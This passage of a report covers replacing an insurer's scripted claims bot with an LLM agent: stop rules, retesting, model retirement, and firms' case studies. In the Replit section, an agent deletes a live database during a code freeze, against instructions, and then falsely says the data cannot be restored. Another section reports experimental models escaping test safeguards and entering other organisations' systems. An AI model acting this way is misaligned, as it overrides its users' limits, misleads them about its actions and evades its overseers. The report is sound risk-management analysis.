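A computer should pick the agent's claims at random, so that the two groups are comparable. Starting with easy claims is safer, but success on those is weak evidence of how the agent will handle hard ones, so the insurer would have to start again at 5% when it added them.

The reviewers should be claims handlers who did not help build the agent. They should work each claim from the invoice without knowing which system decided it, as T-Tech's staff did when they scored resolved cases. A second handler should repeat some of the reviews.

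The insurer should write the stop rules before the agent handles its first real claim, because people who have spent months working on the agent will be tempted to explain away an error.

| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Large payment without approval | One | The bot takes all claims the same day |
| Wrong payments in the first 500 claims | Six | Back to shadow mode |
| Errors on one garage's invoices | Two | The bot takes that garage's claims |
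| Part of the log missing | One hour | Back to shadow mode until someone finds the cause |

The limit of six follows from the error rate the insurer will tolerate. If that rate is 0.5%, an agent that just meets it would average 2.5 wrong payments in 500 claims and would reach six only about 4% of the time. An agent with a 2% error rate would reach six about 93% of the time. The third rule copies T-Tech, which switches automation off for one type of request and leaves the rest running.

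The stop rules apply immediately, but the insurer should use McNemar's test only at the planned end of a comparison. Someone who checks the test statistic five times during the comparison, and stops as soon as it passes 3.84, has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding a difference between two equally good systems.

### Changes that need new tests

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
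| Model | The provider releases a new version | Test set, shadow mode, 5% stage |
| Instruction | Someone rewords a sentence | Test set |
| Tool | The policy search returns a new field | Test set |
| Company policy | The referral limit drops to $800 | New labels for the affected claims, then the test set |

Gupta and colleagues consider it safe to change one step of an instruction without retesting the whole instruction, but *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends rerunning the whole frozen test set. Testing a thousand claims at 5 cents each costs $50, so the insurer has little reason to skip the full test. It should change one thing at a time, as Khatchadourian advises, or it won't know what caused a difference in the results.

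*RADE* (2026) suggests comparing versions by the share of test cases whose outcome changed. If 15 of 1,000 claims change from "pay" to "refer" or the reverse, the share is 1.5%, and a handler reads those 15. This measure misses changes that leave the outcome the same, such as paying under a different J. Smith's policy, so the insurer should also compare the policy and the amount.

A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at some tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, 50 times each. GPT-5.5 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 on all three sets of questions, but its score fell on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions in each set, counting only falls of at least 20 percentage points that chance couldn't explain. Xu and Wu chose question sets that were neither trivial nor impossible for the models, so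 the share of routine claims affected should be smaller.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the version after GPT-5.5, scored 3.9 points lower on following instructions. The drop was only 0.04 points under a lenient marking scheme that ignored small formatting errors. Sol was breaking exact format rules more often, which matters a lot to an insurer whose code rejects any output that isn't on its list.

New models may also need more explicit instructions. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before it answered. Its instructions had never included this step, but GPT-4.1 had inferred it. Adding one sentence fixed the problem, and GPT-5 then did better on nearly every test. *Prompt Migration* (2025) notes that OpenAI had given a similar warning about GPT-4.1.

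A model's behaviour can change without a new version, but this is hard to prove from outside the provider. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the same database function on two days. The first function passed every test and the second failed one. They suspected a silent change by the provider, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness explains the difference just as well.

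### When a provider retires a model

Some changes have a deadline because the provider is retiring the model. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and retired it on November 30. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, but in October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

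Many developers replace retiring models too late. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates from changes to public GitHub code that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. The figure was 13% for one OpenAI service that closed with a year's notice. Public code includes many hobby projects, and only 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs to something broken, so the outage rate at insurers is surely lower.

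Some of the failures were silent. In one dog-breed identification program, the error-handling code kept returning "Golden Retriever" after the model was retired. The windscreen process has a scripted fallback for invalid output, and if its model were retired, every claim would go to that fallback. The fallback should therefore raise an alarm when its use rises sharply.

The shadow month and the three monthly stages take four months, so sixty days' notice isn't enough. The insurer should start testing a successor when it comes out instead of waiting for the notice. Anthropic's page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as safe from retirement until at least September 28, 2027, so the insurer can plan around that date.

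Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month. They treated the old model as the standard to match. They dropped candidates that couldn't keep to the required output format, then those that weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, then one that was too slow. The old instruction worked surprisingly well on the new models, and automatic rewriting didn't clearly improve it. They also compared their automatic graders with human judgments. On the company's own questions, the best grader passed about 38% of the answers that people had marked wrong, though the sample was small. The windscreen insurer can avoid this problem because ordinary code can compare a policy number and an amount with the label.

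A firm could also keep the old model for cases that the new one seems likely to get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested this on small open models by sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Only one of the three examples it discusses showed a clear net gain. A firm that rents its model loses this option when the provider retires the old version.

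### Going back to the bot

Switching back to the old system can make things worse if nobody has practised it. While Knight Capital was losing its $460 million, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then triggered the old faulty function on those servers too (SiliconANGLE, 2013). The insurer should hand a full day's claims back to the bot before it gives the agent more of them, while a failure would still do little damage.

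An unused bot soon stops working because screens change and nobody notices. The last stage therefore leaves 5% of claims with the bot, so that a developer can repair the script if its exception queue suddenly grows. But the insurer keeps paying for maintenance it may have hoped to avoid, and has to make every rule change in both the bot and the agent. It might reasonably retire the bot once the agent has handled a change of model and a year-end audit successfully.

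Switching back doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The log shows which version handled each claim, so the insurer can list the affected ones. It can ask a garage to return an overpayment, or deduct the amount from the next invoice, and it can move a claim from the wrong J. Smith's policy to the right one. It can't recall a refusal letter, so it has to reopen the claim and write again. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends setting out how to reverse each kind of action before allowing an agent to take it. Someone also has to check every claim that was half finished at the switch, since neither system will have a record of what the other did.

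If the agent and the bot both fail, people have to do the work, and they may have forgotten how. Column 2's *BPM2023 Day 2* (2023), a conference report, describes research on firms that lost this knowledge after introducing bots. A second automation could make the loss worse, because the developers who understand the script may leave too. The insurer would need about six handlers to process 10,000 claims a month by hand, and it probably won't keep six. It can have two or three handlers do the monthly reviews so that they stay in practice.

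## What firms have reported after making the change

The insurer's changeover starts with a working bot and ends only after reviewers have compared the agent with the bot claim by claim. Very few firms have published an account of such a switch. Most of the agents that banks, insurers and software companies describe publicly took over work from people or did something new, rather than replacing scripts. News reports often don't make this distinction clear, so the table separates the cases.

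| Firm | Work given to AI | What the AI replaced | Who gave the figures or the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Exceptions in trade accounting and client vetting | Part of people's work, beside the existing rule-based systems | The bank's chief information officer |
| Allianz | Small claims for spoiled food in Australia | People's work, except the final decision | Allianz |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Sorting incoming phone calls | Phone staff, until the bank reversed the job cuts | The bank, disputed by a union |
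| Salesforce | Quizzes for sales staff, customer service | No script that Salesforce mentions | Salesforce |
| A customer of Replit | Writing software | No office process | The customer and Replit's chief executive |
| An unnamed financial firm | The work of more than 50 bots | Scripts | The consultancy that did the job |

### Goldman Sachs and the exceptions

Anthropic engineers spent six months inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs, helping it build agents on Claude. The agents were meant to account for trades and vet new clients, according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*, which summarises a CNBC interview from February 2026. The bank was then "in the early stages" and expected to launch the agents soon.

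Both jobs consist largely of rules, which would normally favour a script. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, says rule-based systems can already settle a high percentage of cases and people deal with the rest, such as an applicant whose driving licence is about to expire. The agents, overseen by people, read the documents for these cases and decide, for example, whether to ask for another document or whether a client's spouse owns part of the same company and needs a separate identity check. The design is similar to that of the windscreen insurer's exception queue.

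Argenti described a bank with hundreds of millions of transactions a day, 1% of which fall outside the rules. Argenti estimated that this would produce thousands of exceptions, but 1% of 100 million is a million. Handling a million exceptions at one minute each would take about 2,400 people a seven-hour day. A large bank can therefore have a strong case for agents even if its scripts work very well.

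The only figure for the benefit comes from Argenti, who said the same group of people can handle "five to ten times the cases". The lower end is plausible where checking is quick, since a handler in the windscreen estimate who spends one minute checking a suggestion instead of five doing the work also gets through five times as many cases. Goldman was still laying out its plans when he said this, and AI News noted that the bank had not shared specific performance figures, so nobody outside Goldman can tell how many exceptions the agents get wrong.

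Some of those errors should be easy to catch. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester, told American Banker that code can check a settlement amount extracted by Claude against the ledger. Client vetting allows fewer such checks, because no ledger records whether the bank should have asked about a spouse. Bandyopadhyay also advised banks to build their processes so they can swap models, since an outage, a price change or an update at one provider could disrupt critical work.

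### Allianz and the spoiled food

Allianz, the German insurer, has published the case closest to the windscreen process. In July 2025 its Australian business launched Project Nemo, which handles claims for food that spoiled during a power cut. The claims are for less than 500 Australian dollars and arrive in large numbers after storms. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents with separate jobs:

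- one plans the work, and another watches over data security
- one checks the customer's cover
- one checks that there was severe weather at the time
- one looks for signs of fraud
- one works out the payment
- one reviews the others' decisions and writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay

Allianz reports an 80% reduction in processing and settlement time, from four days or more to one day or a few hours. Most of the old delay was probably waiting time. Thomas Baach of Allianz Technology explains that claims teams concentrated on more complex claims after a storm, so the small ones sat in a queue. The agents finish in less than five minutes, so most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for the person who handles the last step.

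A script might also have cleared the queue. Customers file their claims online, so some of the inputs are structured, and the checks on cover, weather and amount sound like rules a developer could write. Only the fraud check obviously calls for judgment. Allianz gives no comparison with a scripted version and no error rate for the agents, so its figures are evidence that automation cut the delay, but not that agents were needed.

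Allianz's later account, *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026), differs from the earlier one on processing time and human oversight. It puts the old processing time at around seven days and the new one at less than one, a cut of more than 85%. In 2025 Allianz wrote that payout decisions "are never automated", but the 2026 account mentions only that potential rejections go to experienced handlers. Both statements could be true, but if Allianz now pays straightforward claims without human involvement, it has moved to roughly the arrangement suggested earlier for windscreens, with people concentrating on refusals.

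Allianz automates claims more fully in German pet insurance, where 49.7% were processed without human involvement in 2025. Character recognition extracts the details from an invoice, models check fields such as the date and the policy number, and the system compares them with the policy data. Uncertain cases go to staff. As Allianz describes it, this is much closer to a fixed workflow that uses models to read invoices than to seven agents dividing up a claim.

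An automation rate doesn't measure quality, however. In Mills's *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer warns that a firm can raise its automation rate while doing worse business if the system starts paying claims it shouldn't. Wehmeyer has a commercial interest in the subject, as head of Taktile, which sells decision software to banks and insurers. Allianz's dashboards in Australia compare the AI's output with the outcome of claims. Those results would be more useful to another insurer than the 80% figure, but the two accounts don't include them.

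### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia put 45 customer service jobs under review after it introduced an AI voice system to sort incoming calls. About three weeks later it decided to keep them. According to Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the bank admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", apologised, and let the staff stay, move to another job or leave.

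People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank had claimed the system cut calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union called this a lie. TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* reports that members told the union calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. Neither side published call records.

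The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week would hardly have justified the cuts. At 37.5 hours a week each, 45 people work about 1,690 hours, or about 50 minutes for each of those calls. If a call took ten minutes, the system would have saved 333 hours a week, the work of about nine people. It may also have shortened the calls it passed on to staff, but it would have had to shorten them a great deal to account for the remaining jobs.

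The bank admitted a mistake about staffing, which does not establish the claim in TechRadar's headline that the AI failed to perform. The voice system's accuracy remains unknown. The bank also continued to pursue automation. It later cut about 120 jobs, after a round of about 300, as part of a wider AI programme, although the summary of Henderson's *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (2026) links only six positions directly to automation.

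This case involved people rather than a script, so it doesn't show whether agents are better than bots, but it is relevant to the order in which a firm makes changes. The windscreen insurer should watch the exception queue through at least one busy period before deciding how many handlers it can do without.

### Salesforce adds a script

Salesforce, which makes customer management software, sells agents under the name Agentforce. In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that the product sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. One of them, Sanjna Parulekar, said, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that she cited the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions.

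Salesforce disputes that it has lost trust in the models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan that the models remain essential for conversation but become less consistent as a process gets more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services or healthcare. The two accounts differ more on Salesforce's attitude toward the models than on what it did. In both, it has moved part of the work from the model to fixed rules.

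Salesforce announced Agent Script, the tool for this, in October 2025. A firm writes rules for part of a process and leaves other parts to a model (Fortune, 2025). According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, the model runs only where the script contains a prompt for it, so anyone reading the script can see which parts the model handles. Thattai gave the example of Adecco, a recruitment company whose agents talk freely with job candidates while code ensures that every screening step takes place.

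Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes one of the company's own agents, which wrote and marked quizzes to teach sales staff about new products. Its questions were good on some days, but on others it focused on a technical detail, from a 50-page document, that no seller would need. Salesforce reports that the agent worked after the company added the right controls, but gives no before-and-after scores.

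Salesforce first gave its customer service agent loose instructions, and the agent recommended competitors' software to customers. The company then barred it from mentioning any other company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee, which returned the judgment to the model. A firm that tightens an agent's rules after it makes mistakes will probably need to loosen some of them later.

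A weaker source, the website Audience Intelligence, reports a simpler failure at Vivint, a home security company that used Agentforce for customer support. The agent was supposed to send a survey after every conversation but sometimes didn't, and no one could find out why. The reported fix was an if-then rule that sends the survey when the conversation ends, so if the story is right, the step didn't need a model.

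Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* admits that the company's first agents "didn't always behave as intended" even with detailed prompts, which is unusual for a vendor. The guide's account of why customers need both agents and scripts to restrain them is partly advertising, though, because Salesforce sells both.

### The Replit deletion and the banks' precautions

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it to build an application when it deleted the live database. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had also told the agent to show every proposed change before making it.

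Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund, and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, according to SFist (2025). Like putting the $1,000 limit in the payment tool, this would restrict what the agent is able to do. The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent had the access it needed to break it.

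The agent made matters worse by telling Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that returns an application, including its database, to an earlier state. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an OECD incident record with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless lists permanent data loss. Newspapers also quoted the agent's admission that it had "panicked", but this doesn't establish the cause of the deletion.

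This case is relevant because it is the best-documented example of an agent crossing a limit that existed only in its instructions. It did not involve an office script, however, and a coding agent with full access to a database is very different from one that looks up insurance policies.

In a more serious incident in 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped the safeguards of a test and got into systems at several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, several large and mid-sized American banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the banks are limiting which systems an agent can access and how long it can work, and are keeping passwords and records out of its reach. One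 source described a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the newest models.

No bank had suffered such an incident itself, according to *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), The News International's retelling of the Reuters report. Banks are also testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because switching off an agent can interrupt the work. They are running these tests after launch, and the windscreen insurer would be making a similar preparation if it practised a return to the bot.

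A study by Wolters Kluwer, a supplier of compliance software, found that most banks were unprepared to stop an out-of-control AI model or report the failure (Crosman, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, June 2026).

### Bots replaced by agents

The one account of replacing scripted automation with agents comes from a consultancy. *Transforming Legacy RPA into Agentic AI for a Financial Services Firm* claims that an unnamed client replaced more than 50 bots with agents and cut maintenance costs by 60%. Before that, some of the bots failed every week, and 12 engineers spent most of their time repairing them.

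Nobody can check this without the client's name. The starting point also looks unusual, with 12 engineers for about 50 bots, or roughly one for every four. Such a firm might have saved a good deal by rewriting the bots properly. The 60% covers only maintenance and leaves out the model's fees and the wrong decisions, which in the windscreen estimates could outweigh everything else. A buyer given such a figure by a supplier should ask to speak to the client and to see results for the same cases under both systems.

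BNY, an American bank, is a more credible example of growth, though not of replacement. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that the bank went from 70 working "digital employees" to over 130 within a year, and mentions this alongside its 21% growth in pre-tax income. Banks' profits depend on interest rates, markets and much else, so the income figure is not evidence about the agents. The number of digital employees doesn't measure how much work they finish or how often a person has to correct them.

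### What surveys add to the cases

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. They received 306 responses, but their main results come from the 86 that described a system in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% (margin of error about ±12 percentage points) reported that their agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. The sample record for claim 5203, with five tool calls before the handler's approval, would be typical.

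Similarly, 16 of the 20 teams interviewed used a workflow with steps that people had fixed in advance. One system, which helps obtain approval from health insurers, always looks up the insurance cover, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. The agent works freely only within each step. Several other teams gave their agents read-only access, or had code check the agents' work before it took effect.

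Most of these teams can't say whether an agent was the right choice, because only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with non-agent software or with people. Another 26% thought that no meaningful comparison existed. Of those who had made a comparison, 83% preferred the agent. But the survey's main results cover only systems that reached a trial or full use, so the 83% would leave out a team that tested an agent, found a script better and dropped the agent.

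Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people in their own professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed measures of how common each practice is. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so firms may trust current models with longer runs than the study found, although the banks' precautions of November 2026 include new limits on how long agents can work.

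Adoption figures from surveys depend mostly on how broadly the question defines an agent. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025. Three-quarters were testing, introducing or already using some form of agent, but only 15% were considering, testing or introducing fully autonomous ones. A PwC survey from about the same time found that 79% of companies had adopted agents in some capacity. The windscreen insurer would count as an adopter in both surveys if it had one agent suggesting policies for 300 claims a month. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI poised for progress in 2026* calls the data on successful use conflicting. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* finds that interest is widespread but few companies use agents at scale, because most can't justify moving beyond narrow gains in efficiency.

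Reliable counts of cancelled projects in banking and insurance don't seem to exist. People instead cite two Gartner forecasts, both of which use the figure 40%. One, which OODA Loop repeats, is that 40% of agent projects will be cancelled by 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls. The other, from Gartner (2026), is that 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 after incidents expose gaps in governance. The first is a share of projects and the second a share of firms, so an enterprise with 50 agents that reduced the autonomy of one would add to the second figure but not the first. Both are predictions, so it is a mistake to quote them as failure rates.

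### Which results reach the public

Firms announce successes and rarely announce failures, which distorts any collection of cases. Suppose 100 insurers try an agent on claims and 30 keep it. If 15 of those 30 publish an account, and two of the other 70 do, 88% of the published accounts will describe successes, although only 30% of the insurers succeeded. Even a modest difference in willingness to publish would make the public record unreliable for estimating a success rate.

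Goldman Sachs and Allianz described their own projects, and neither reported any problems. The failures became public because people outside the firms had reason to publicise them. A union contested the Commonwealth Bank's job cuts, and an angry customer posted screenshots of the Replit deletion. Salesforce published its own difficulties, but it was selling a product that addressed them.

People outside the firm are unlikely to notice most errors in a claims process. If the windscreen agent charged 50 repairs a month to the wrong customers' policies, the insurer would correct the files, write some letters and perhaps tell its regulator. The garages would have been paid, so they would have no reason to complain, and many of the customers would never check their policies. If the insurer then went back to its script, the only trace might be a cancelled software contract.

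Timing adds to the bias, because companies tend to publish when a system launches, before a change of model, an audit or a rare type of claim has had time to cause trouble. Allianz published its first account about four months after launch. Its second came after about eight months and was a little more informative, as it described the dashboards and the rule on rejections. Other insurers would learn more from a third account that gave the share of decisions Allianz's handlers overturned and the number of claims paid in error.

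Public reports can also make results look worse than they are. Dramatic failures get far more coverage than an agent that clears an exception queue without incident, and a bank may prefer not to tell its competitors what works well. Some reports also exaggerate reversals. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, for example, groups the Commonwealth Bank with firms abandoning automated customer support. A firm deciding about its own process will therefore learn more from running an agent on its own claims in shadow mode for a month than from counting other firms' announcements.
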